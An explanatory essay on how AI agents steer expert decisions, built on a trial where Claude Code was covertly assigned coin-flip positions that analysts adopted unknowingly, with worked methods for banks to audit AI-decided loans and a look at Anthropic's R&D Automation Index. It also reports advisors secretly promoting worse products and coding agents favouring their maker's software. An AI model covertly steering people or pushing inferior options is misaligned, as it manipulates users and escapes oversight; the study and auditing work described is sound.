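Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises a randomised trial that Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They asked 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, the methods for working out whether one thing causes another, to carry out a study with Claude Code for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it. The board would decide based on whether the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but it had not said how to measure productivity.

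The analysts therefore had to make four decisions before they could recommend anything. For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The researchers call this preference the agent's lean. A fifth flip set its lean on the final recommendation. The table lists the four analytical decisions and how often analysts followed the lean on each, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

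| Decision | Option A | Option B | Followed the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally | By how much each produces | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels, adjusted for differences between farms | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership | 81% |

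Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point and make the best honest case for it. They barred the agent from inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, and let it change its position if the data clearly contradicted the lean. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that none of them suspected the agent had been assigned a position.

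### From 86% to 72 points

Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. This overstates the agent's influence, because an analyst who ignored it completely would still match a coin flip half the time. A better measure is:

influence = P(person chooses A | AI favours A) − P(person chooses A | AI favours B)

If analysts follow the agent 86% of the time whichever option it favours, they choose A 86% of the time when the agent favours A and 14% of the time when it favours B. The agent's influence is 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated the same figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83 points.

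If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the 72 points mean that in 72 of every 100 decisions, the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favoured. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the coin happened to match that choice in about 14. Together, the 72 and the 14 make up the 86% of decisions in which the analyst appeared to follow the agent.

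The formula also works when people strongly prefer one option. Suppose most analysts prefer to measure yield per hectare, so 96% choose it when the agent favours it and 24% still choose it when the agent favours the alternative. The difference is again 72 points.

### The final recommendation

The agent's direct effect on the recommendation was much weaker. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The paper reports a 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). A trial with only 50 recommendations could easily miss a real effect of that size.

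Once analysts had an estimate, they often had little left to decide about the recommendation, because each analytical choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only which way the agent leaned on the four earlier decisions to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

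Something similar could happen with the van loan if an officer accepts the AI's view that only the past six months of a self-employed driver's income should count. The driver may then fall below the bank's income threshold, and the officer would personally refuse the loan, correctly applying the bank's rules. An analyst who examined only the refusal would find very little AI influence, because the AI had influenced the choice of which income to count, two steps earlier.

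### Changing a stated view

In 38 of the roughly 200 analytical decisions, the analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts then switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. The effect is large, but it is based on few cases.

One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before giving it to Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two of the main decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation." It's unclear from the reply whether the analyst was convinced or just no longer felt like arguing. Herdagdelen and colleagues don't claim to know which was more common in the trial, but either way the coin flip determined the choice.

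The trial found little sign that experience protects people from this effect. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the effect did not vary reliably with research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. With 50 people, though, the trial could have detected only large differences between groups.

### Explanations without the AI

After the task, a questionnaire asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They could not look back at their conversations with the agent. Most recalled their decisions accurately, but 77% of them repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

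The 77% is weaker evidence of influence than the coin flips. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and people who give a reason don't usually say where they first heard it. An analyst might have known the argument for years, since textbooks on causal inference make the case for comparing changes over time. The 77% does show that an organisation would learn little about the AI's role from written justifications.

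Asking people how confident they are wouldn't help much either. On a scale from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation), analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

Experts misjudged what had influenced them long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices affected both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted the prices had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the properties' features and their own judgement.

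### How far the trial generalises

The trial is strong evidence that an AI can determine experts' choices without their noticing, but the 72 points shouldn't be applied directly to other work. The client was fictional and the data synthetic, so nobody would lose money over a careless choice. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of analysis experience.

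The researchers also chose decisions with two defensible options, so the trial measured influence where the evidence left room for it. In lending, many files probably have only one sensible outcome, and an officer might well resist an AI that recommended a loan to someone with no income. To estimate the AI's influence on lending as a whole, a bank would need to know what share of its applications have more than one defensible outcome.

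An agent told to argue for one side may also be more persuasive than an ordinary one. But ordinary agents have leans too. With no assigned lean, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* found another lean in coding agents. When free to choose, Claude wrote code that used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time.

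An agent that always leans the same way could have larger effects than one that leans at random. The coin flips pushed about half of the 50 analysts each way, so their effects roughly cancelled out. If 50 teams used the same agent without coin flips, most might reach the same answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register plans in advance so that they can't pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and registering late weakens that protection. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which would probably appear in any reasonable analysis, but more for a borderline result like the one for the final recommendation.

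### When following the AI is reasonable

An analyst who accepts an agent's honest argument for one of two defensible options hasn't made an error. People often take advice from competent colleagues, and nobody has time to think through every statistical choice from scratch. If the agent is also better than the analyst at avoiding mistakes, following its advice may be the most responsible choice.

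The trial offers some support for this. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know who had used AI found serious flaws in the work of six of these analysts (55%), compared with three of the 50 who used Claude Code (6%). The AI users also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes compared with 90. The gap in flaws is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and the trial can't show how much of the gap the AI caused.

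The results were less encouraging in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), where 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the test into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less of it. The two studies are small and differ in their tasks and tools, so it is hard to say whether heavier use of an agent generally makes work more or less reliable.

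Even a lower error rate would justify only some of the deference to the agent. For example, weighting farms by production rather than equally gives large farms more influence on the result. That choice is partly about whose interests count, and an agent's skill at writing code is no reason to adopt its answer. A reviewer looking for mistakes wouldn't find one in either weighting.

The argument also assumes that people would stop following the advice if it became bad. In September 2026, Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues published an experiment in which 233 people rated options before and after consulting an AI advisor (described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). Some advisors secretly aimed to promote a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that locked the buyer into a subscription. Preferences for the worse options rose by up to 38 percentage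 points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones. At least three-quarters of participants still called these advisors helpful.

*AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalising mistakes made them more careful, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI.

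So an organisation may have good reasons to let its staff follow an AI, but it shouldn't assume that staff would notice if those reasons no longer held. It also needs to know that the AI is making the choices before it can decide whether it wants the AI to make them.

### Clues in the transcript

An organisation that keeps full transcripts could recover three useful clues about deference.

One signal is whether the person stated a view before the AI did. An officer might write, "I'm inclined to approve this because of the hospital letter. What am I missing?" Another might only ask what to do. In 77% of decisions in the trial, the agent gave its side before the analyst had taken a position. A model could label the order of opinions in thousands of transcripts, but an officer may form a firm view while reading and never type it. An opinion the officer states first may also have come from another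 AI session, which the bank may not have if staff use personal accounts.

Researchers can recover some of this missing use when people volunteer their chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) linked donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions on a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Only 1% of submissions involved AI help, but 68% of the observed workers had used it at least once. In a separate survey, one in eight workers reported ever doing so. The observed workers all used ChatGPT weekly, which explains part of the gap, but the gap still suggests caution about relying on self-reports.

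Another clue is whether the person saw a real alternative. For each important choice, an analyst can check whether the transcript names another option, gives a reason for it, and includes a question from the person about it, though a person may see an alternative without considering it. The agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a side nor asked for alternatives. Turner (2026), a data scientist, suggests in *AI advice and expert judgment* that users write standing instructions telling the agent to point out such choices and explain why an expert might choose differently. This would also make the choices much easier to find in a log.

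The last clue is how closely the person's reasons match the AI's text. For example, an officer's note might give "insufficient evidence of sustained income recovery" as the reason for a refusal, ten minutes after the AI used the same phrase. Software can search for shared phrases, and a model can judge whether differently worded passages make the same argument.

Some matches would occur anyway, because officers and the AI use the same policy manual. The bank can estimate how many by comparing each note with what the AI wrote about a similar application that the officer never saw. If 60% of notes match the AI's text on their own case and 45% match its text on the similar case, only the extra 15 points are evidence that officers took their reasons from the AI. The test is useless if the officer asked the AI to write the note. It can also miss officers who follow the AI completely but explain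 the decision in their own words.

An application is worth examining more closely if the AI gave its recommendation first, nobody mentioned an alternative, and the officer's note repeats the AI's argument. But an officer who had read the file carefully and reached the same conclusion independently could leave the same record.

### Why agreement in a log isn't influence

Suppose the bank's AI recommends refusing 500 of 1,000 applications and approving the rest. Officers refuse 430 of the 500 it recommended refusing and 70 of the 500 it recommended approving. The formula gives 86% − 14% = 72 points, the same as in the trial.

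The AI's true influence could still be zero, because the officers read the same files as the AI and might have refused the same 500 applications without seeing a recommendation. The influence could also be 72 points, if the officers would otherwise have been equally likely to refuse applications in both groups, and the log would be identical. In the trial, the coin flips ruled out prior agreement as the explanation, because a coin flip can't depend on the data or on what the analyst already thought.

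Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If the AI always treats a recent missed payment as disqualifying, the bank will have no cases where the AI argued for leniency, so half of the formula can't be calculated. The more consistently the AI leans one way, the less an analyst can learn about its effect from ordinary use.

People can also influence the AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes how AI assistants may adopt a user's framing of a question and play down inconvenient evidence. If an officer writes that an application looks weak and the AI then recommends a refusal, the workflow log may record only that the AI proposed the refusal and the officer agreed, even though the officer made the decision and the AI followed it.

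### Recording a view first

The bank can get much better evidence by asking officers for a provisional decision, with a reason, before the software shows them the AI's recommendation. If an officer provisionally approves an application, then refuses it after seeing the AI recommend refusal, the log records a change of mind that an ordinary log would miss.

Some of these changes would happen without the AI. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) report in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* that researchers' judgements of early-stage ideas change over time, and a loan officer who looks at a file twice may also notice something new. The bank therefore needs a comparison group. Suppose officers record provisional decisions on 1,000 applications and the AI disagrees with 200 of them. For a random 100 of those, the software shows the officer the AI's recommendation. For the other 100, it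 only asks the officer to look again. If officers switch on 30 applications in the first group and 8 in the second, seeing the recommendation raised the switching rate by 22 percentage points, give or take about 10. In the second group, the software can show the recommendation after the officer has answered again, so that those applicants also get the benefit of a second opinion.

That figure isn't comparable with the trial's 72 points, because it compares an AI that disagrees with the officer to one that is silent, and it includes only officers who already had a view. The form should let officers answer "unsure", because forcing them to guess would record views they don't hold, which the AI could then appear to overturn. When an officer is unsure, the bank can't use a recorded view to detect influence and has to vary the AI's lean instead.

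As with inserted errors, the bank should use closed cases and tell officers that such tests take place. It could pick applications that two senior officers agree could reasonably have gone either way, and have the AI make the best honest case for a randomly chosen outcome. About 400 independent judgements would be enough to estimate the AI's influence to within roughly 10 percentage points. But officers may behave differently when no real applicant is waiting.

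Recording a view also changes the behaviour it measures. An officer who has written down "approve" has thought about the case and may be reluctant to back down, so officers may defer less on these applications than on the rest. A bank that wants less deference might therefore require a provisional decision on every difficult case. But officers would then have to read each file before seeing the AI's summary, which would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

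## Estimating whether a shift has happened

Suppose the bank's board asks whether AI decides more loan applications than it did a year ago. The bank has token counts, agent logs, override rates and a classifier's labels, and each can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to who decides. It could work towards an answer in seven steps:

1. List the types of decision, such as renewing a loan or refusing one, and write down what counts as AI-decided.
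2. Give each type a weight for its stakes before anyone sees the results.
3. Choose which signals to track.
4. Draw an audit sample and establish who decided each case in it.
5. Use the audit to correct the classifier's errors.
6. Test whether the share has changed, and when.
7. Look for other explanations.

The bank might count an application as AI-decided if the AI's output settled the outcome, no existing rule had already settled it, and no officer opened the applicant's file before the decision took effect. Two people applying this definition to the same case would usually agree. But any case in which an officer read the file and then adopted the AI's view would count as the officer's decision, so the bank would still need randomised tests to measure the AI's influence on officers.

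### What a 28% total can hide

Suppose the bank handles 10,000 applications a month, and AI decides 25% of the 9,500 routine renewals and 90% of the 500 refusals. AI then decides 2,825 applications, or 28% of the total. Officers make only 50 of the 500 refusals, but a board that saw only the 28% figure might conclude that they still make most of the important decisions.

The total can also stay the same while the bank hands its most serious decisions to AI. If AI had settled 29% of the renewals and 10% of the refusals a year earlier, the total would have been 28% then too.

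One remedy is to weight decisions by their stakes. The AI's weighted share is 39% if a refusal counts five times as much as a renewal, 58% if it counts 20 times as much, and 80% if it counts 100 times as much. Scales such as criticality and reversibility can help people choose a weight, but no statistical method can establish the right one. Someone who picks the weight after seeing the data can get almost any answer between 25% and 90%. The bank should fix the weights in advance, keep them the same from year to year, and always report the separate shares for renewals and refusals as well.

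The bank should choose its signals in advance, because checking many signals makes a false alarm more likely. If it watches twenty unrelated signals and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give a false alarm. The bank should also use exact records where it has them. The agent log already identifies the applications that AI closed under a standing rule, so the bank needs a classifier only for the rest.

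### Auditing 400 applications

In the audit, people read the transcript, the workflow log and the applicant's file for each sampled case and apply the counting rule. The margin of error for a random sample of 400, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ 400)

This comes to 4.4 percentage points for a share of 28% and peaks at 4.9 points for a share of 50%.

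*AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US-listed companies, warns that financial auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. It suggests, for example, looking for unrecorded sales among shipping documents. The bank should likewise draw its sample from the ledger of all loan decisions. If it sampled only cases with an AI log, it would miss every officer who pasted a file into a personal chatbot account. A sample from the ledger could include those cases, but auditors might still not notice that a chatbot was used.

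Some evidence will be missing. Under the same standard, auditors who can't examine an item ask whether their conclusion would still hold if that item were wrong. If the bank has lost the transcripts for 20 of the 400 cases, it can count all 20 as AI-decided and then all 20 as officer-decided. The two results will differ by five percentage points, and the missing transcripts can't change a conclusion that holds for both. The bank should also find out why the transcripts are missing, especially if they all come from one department.

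A larger sample won't fix the auditors' mistakes. The bank should have two people separately judge some of the same cases and report how often they disagree.

### Why refusals need their own sample

A random sample of 400 applications would contain only about 20 refusals. If AI had decided 18 of them, AI's true share of all refusal decisions could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

The PCAOB lets auditors divide items into similar groups and sample each group separately. Suppose the bank audits 200 renewals and 200 refusals instead. The margin for refusals shrinks to about three points, partly because 200 is a large fraction of the 500 refusals. The margin for the overall share widens from 4.4 to 5.7 points, but the more precise estimate for refusals seems well worth that loss.

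The bank must then weight the two groups by their real sizes, 95% and 5%. If it pooled the 400 audited cases without weighting them, it would report that AI decides 58% of applications, about twice the true figure.

A random sample will often miss very rare decisions. Suppose five of the month's 10,000 applications come from businesses that would close without the loan. A random sample of 400 would include none of the five about 82% of the time. Even if the auditors found no AI decisions in the sample, AI could still have decided up to about 75 of the 10,000. Under the standard, auditors should examine an item individually when they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, and the bank should do the same with these five.

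### Correcting the classifier

Audits are slow. Reading 400 files as long as the van driver's at 250 words a minute would take more than 500 hours. A classifier can label all 10,000 applications every month, but it makes mistakes.

Suppose the classifier labelled 20% of applications AI-decided last January and 35% this January. An audit found that it correctly labels 80% of the applications that AI decided (its sensitivity is 0.80) and 90% of those that officers decided (its specificity is 0.90). Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two ways a case can test positive:

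observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For last January, this is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 14%. For this January, it is 36%. The table shows where the labels come from and adds a case in which a model update had cut the classifier's specificity to 0.80.

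| Month | Applications AI decided | Of those, labelled AI-decided | Officer decisions wrongly labelled AI-decided | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last January | 1,429 (14%) | 1,143 | 857 | 20% |
| This January, same classifier | 3,571 (36%) | 2,857 | 643 | 35% |
| This January, specificity 0.80 | 2,500 (25%) | 2,000 | 1,500 | 35% |

Last January, the classifier labeled 89% of all applications correctly, but 43% of its "AI-decided" labels were wrong. Officers decided far more applications than the AI did, so a 10% error rate on their cases produced hundreds of false "AI-decided" labels.

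The last row is more worrying. Using the original error rates, the bank would report a rise of 21 points. If specificity had fallen to 0.80, the true rise would be only 11 points, and the other 10 points would come from classifier drift. The bank could even get the direction wrong. If AI's true share had fallen to 12% while specificity dropped to 0.80, the classifier would label 27% of applications AI-decided. The bank would correct this to 25% using the old error rates and report a large rise.

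*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data. AI judges marked two language models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the better model appeared to be 22 or 33 points worse, depending on the judge, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. The shared error rates did not fit both models because the judges were much worse at marking the better model's answers. The uncorrected scores also ranked the better model lower, but the difference between them was closer to the true value.

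### Checking for drift

When the bank changes its classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same audited cases. In last January's audit, officers had decided about 343 of the 400 applications. The old version would mislabel about 34 of these and a version with a specificity of 0.80 would mislabel about 69, a difference that would be easy to notice.

This test won't catch every problem. For example, officers may have started pasting the AI's wording into their own notes, which would cause an unchanged classifier to misattribute more of their decisions to the AI. Detecting that would require auditing new cases.

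Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1, a standard summary of a test's quality, for each group and checking whether it differs between them. In the lender's case, it falls from 0.70 to 0.60, but with audits of 400 in each January, the margin on that difference is about 0.14, so the bank couldn't distinguish the fall from chance. Specificity alone also falls by 0.10, but with a margin of about 0.06, which is clear evidence of drift. The bank should therefore check sensitivity and specificity separately as well. Fiedler also treats the summary as a warning signal and doesn't take a reassuring result as proof that the error rates match.

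### How precise the correction is

A corrected share can look much more precise than it is. If the bank treated 0.80 and 0.90 as exact, the margin on this January's 36% would be only 1.3 points, because the classifier labelled all 10,000 applications. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common methods make this assumption. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes the uncertainty in the audited error rates. A simple version of that formula, applied to an audit of 400 this January, gives a margin of 4.9 points.

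Simply counting the AI decisions among those 400 audited cases gives a margin of 4.7 points, slightly smaller than the corrected estimate's margin. This correction therefore adds nothing in a month with a fresh random audit.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of both sources. It starts from the audited share and adjusts for how typical the sample was. Suppose the auditors find that AI decided 34% of the 400 cases, while the classifier's figures are 33% for those cases and 35% for all 10,000. The sample probably contains slightly too few AI decisions, so the method raises the estimate to about 35.4%. In this example, it would cut the margin to about 3.4 points, as much as auditing another 360 cases would. Fiedler found it the most reliable of the corrections tested, although it also gave distorted results when the judge was very poor.

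The older correction is useful mainly in months without an audit. Lee and colleagues show that it can remain valid when AI's true share changes, provided the classifier's error rates stay the same. The bank could audit once or twice a year and correct the months in between, as long as the classifier and the way officers write stay the same. When deriving the correction's accuracy, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the audited cases are independent of the cases being corrected.

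The margin of error should also reflect that cases from the same source tend to be alike. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers estimated the model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of comments and used them to correct the result for 65,704 pairs. To calculate the margin, they drew whole papers at random, with all their pairs, and recalculated the result, repeating this 10,000 times. If the bank saves effort by auditing 40 cases from each of ten officers, it should draw officers at random in the same way, with all their audited cases. The margin could easily be twice as wide as for 400 cases chosen at random.

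The correction fails if the classifier finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions. The judge reported no failures in one batch, but that result puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people check cases independently, because the judge may be unable to detect the failures. The same study warns against mixing units. Its judge caught about a fifth of the failure patterns, but the rate that needed correcting was per turn of conversation. The bank would make this mistake if it measured sensitivity per application and then used it to correct a count of individual decisions, since one application may involve several.

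### Finding the date of a change

A comparison of two Januaries can't show when the share changed. For that, the bank needs a monthly series and a change-point test. The simplest, known as CUSUM, splits the series at every possible date and compares the averages before and after. In the version described by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, the score for each date is:

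score = √(months before × months after ÷ total months) × difference in averages ÷ monthly scatter

The scatter is the standard deviation of ordinary month-to-month variation. The most likely date of a change is the one with the highest score.

A jump from 20% to 35% hardly needs a test, but a smaller one does. Suppose the classifier's share averages 20% for twelve months and 24% for the next twelve, with a standard deviation of three points around each average. The score for a change in the middle is √6 × 4 ÷ 3, or 3.3. For a single date chosen in advance, a score above 2.0 would be significant at the 5% level. The bank tried 23 dates, so it needs a higher threshold. Dividing the 5% by 23 raises the threshold to about 3.1, which the score just exceeds. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that this rule is stricter than necessary, and recommend simulating many series without a change to find a better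 threshold.

Recent changes are much harder to detect. If the same four-point rise had happened three months ago, the score would be 2.2, and the bank would miss it. Small changes are harder still, because detecting a change half as large takes about four times as much data. To find a two-point rise as easily, the bank would need eight years of monthly figures instead of two.

The test also assumes that each month's random variation is independent of the last. This is rarely true in lending, since a busy spring affects several months in a row. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, the bank should multiply the threshold by about 1.7, which raises it to 5.3. The four-point rise would no longer count as evidence of a change.

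Even a real change tends to look larger than it was, because the bank measures only the changes big enough to pass the test. In one of Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations, where the test detected a change about half the time, the estimated size was 62% too large on average. When the test detected nearly every change, the estimate was only 6% to 7% too large. The bank can avoid this by estimating the size of the change from a new audit.

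A test for one change may also work poorly if there were several changes, according to *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026). For example, a share that rises in March and falls back in September has similar averages in the early and late months. Plotting the series first is a sensible precaution.

Weekly and seasonal patterns can cause false alarms too. When Anthropic began sampling conversations continuously, it found that personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions in the United States were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. The bank should compare whole weeks, and preferably the same months in different years.

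If the classifier's error rates stay fixed, the test gives the same result for raw and corrected shares, because the correction multiplies every difference by the same factor. But a fall in specificity produces a change point even if AI's true share stays the same. If that share is 14%, a drop in specificity from 0.90 to 0.80 would immediately raise the observed share from 20% to 29%.

### New models, new defaults and new cases

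A change in usage data can have several explanations. The share of Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic classed as "directive" rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. New product features may explain the fall, but Anthropic (2026) also used a newer model to classify the November sample. It says that switching classification models usually has modest effects, although an earlier switch had exaggerated the rise in automation up to August. Each sample also covered only seven days.

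These explanations would mean different things for a bank. If only the classifier changed, there may have been no shift. If a manager changed a default so that small refusals go out without approval, AI does decide more, but the officers may trust it no more than before. If the bank received more applications of the kind that AI usually settles, AI decides a larger share of the total even though the bank treats each type as it did last year.

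A change in the mix of cases is the easiest explanation to check. Suppose a recession doubles refusals to 1,000 and leaves 9,000 renewals, while AI still settles 90% of refusals and 25% of renewals. Its overall share rises from 28% to 32%, but it stays at 28% when recalculated with last year's mix, so the whole rise came from the change in cases. This check works only if the case types are narrow enough. If van loans and mortgages both count as renewals, a change in the balance between them could still look like delegation.

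The people using the AI can change as well. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic offers this growth as one reason the tool's longest runs became shorter. A bank that has just hired many officers should also calculate the share for only the officers who worked there in both years.

To isolate the effect of a new AI model, the bank can first give it to a randomly chosen half of its branches. If AI's share rises from 14% to 25% in those branches and from 14% to 18% in the others, the new model accounts for about seven points. The bank should audit cases from both groups, because the classifier may be worse at reading the new model's transcripts. Without a staggered release, the bank can at least compare cases handled by the same model. Anthropic did this when it compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork, because 54% of Claude Code sessions used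 Opus, its most capable type of model, while 10% of chat and Cowork sessions did.

The history of permission settings shows exactly when a new default took effect and which applications it affected. If the default covers refusals of applications under $5,000, AI's share should jump for those and stay level for larger ones. A jump in both would point to another cause. Defaults also make it harder to interpret the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users. Anthropic notes that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had.

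Banks often change several things at once. If the new model arrived in March and the new default in April, a change-point test probably couldn't separate their effects unless the jump was large, because the precision of the estimated date depends mainly on the size of the jump. The bank should keep a dated list of every change to its models, settings, policies and classifier, and avoid making two in the same quarter if it can.

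### Patterns and what to check next

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| AI-decided share jumps when the classifier changes | Classifier drift, or a real shift at the same time | Run both versions on the same audited cases |
| Share jumps when the bank's AI model changes | Officers accept more of its proposals, or the classifier misreads its transcripts | Audit new cases and compare branches still using the old model |
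| Share jumps when a permission changes | Delegation through a setting, or another change that month | Compare applications the setting covers with those it doesn't |
| Share rises slowly with no obvious date | Growing trust, new staff or a gradual change in applicants | Follow the same officers and types of application |
| Total rises but the share within each type is flat | A new mix of cases | Recalculate with last year's mix |
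| Total is flat but AI settles more refusals | Delegation of grave decisions, hidden by routine ones | Audit refusals separately |
| Overrides and review times both fall | A more accurate AI, easier cases or less careful officers | Insert known errors |
| Overrides fall but review times don't | A more accurate AI, or officers who read the file and defer anyway | Randomly vary which option the AI favours on closed cases |
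| Tokens per case rise but the AI-decided share doesn't | Longer files, more reasoning, repeated context, or AI decisions the classifier misses | Compare similar cases with the same model and settings, then audit some |
| Classifier finds no AI decisions | There are none, or the classifier can't recognise them | Audit a random sample regardless of its labels |

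## What AI companies report about themselves

A bank can audit its own cases, but an outsider who wants to know whether AI has started making decisions inside an AI company has to start with vendor-reported metrics. These are the figures about AI use that the AI's developer or seller chooses to publish.

AI companies' own research is the fullest test of such figures. When Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude, it is both vendor and customer, so it can hold all five layers of record, from token counts to outcomes, and see what users did with Claude's answers. The stakes are also high because the decisions include which abilities to build and whether to release them.

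### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. To measure the first, it introduces the R&D Automation Index, which borrows a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

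Epoch AI's researchers wanted a list of what AI researchers do that was more detailed than the US Labor Department's. They came up with more than sixty tasks in six groups, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
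| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the outputs |
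| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to improve on them.

Anthropic applied the scale to about 15,000 tasks, drawn from a sample of its staff and grouped into 542 categories. Claude served as both assessor and judge. The share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts the verb in quotation marks, and that caution seems reasonable.

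Claude's ratings agreed with those of staff 59% of the time, while staff agreed with one another only 35% of the time. If agreement means choosing exactly the same level, 35% is poor. For example, if half of all ratings were level 3 and a quarter each were levels 2 and 4, two people who rated tasks at random in those proportions would agree 38% of the time.

Claude may have agreed with staff more than they agreed with each other because it was good at predicting the typical employee's opinion. Suppose each task has a consensus level, Claude always picks it, and each employee independently picks it 59% of the time. Two employees would then both pick it 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), and they would agree a few percentage points more often than that because they would sometimes choose the same other level. The two reported figures roughly fit this explanation, but they don't show whether the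 typical employee is right.

The rise in the reported share is more believable than its current size. If Claude had often mistaken lower levels for level 4, it should have put more than 1% of tasks there at the start, assuming Anthropic rated both periods the same way. But as more tasks approach the boundary between levels 3 and 4, Claude has more chances to misclassify them. Suppose Claude now recognises 60% of the tasks it leads and wrongly counts 20% of the others as level 4. If it actually led 15% of tasks, the reported share would be 26%.

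The 26% figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the important work. If the index counted every category once, Claude would lead about 141 of the 542 categories, and the choice of which model to train next could be among the 401 it doesn't lead.

### Does "leads" mean "decides"?

At level 4, a person still approves the outputs, and in Anthropic's example a human approves deployment. This resembles the third way of refusing the van loan, in which the AI prepares the refusal and an officer clicks to release it. The human keeps formal authority, but the index cannot distinguish an engineer who studies the change before approving it from one who clicks after nine seconds.

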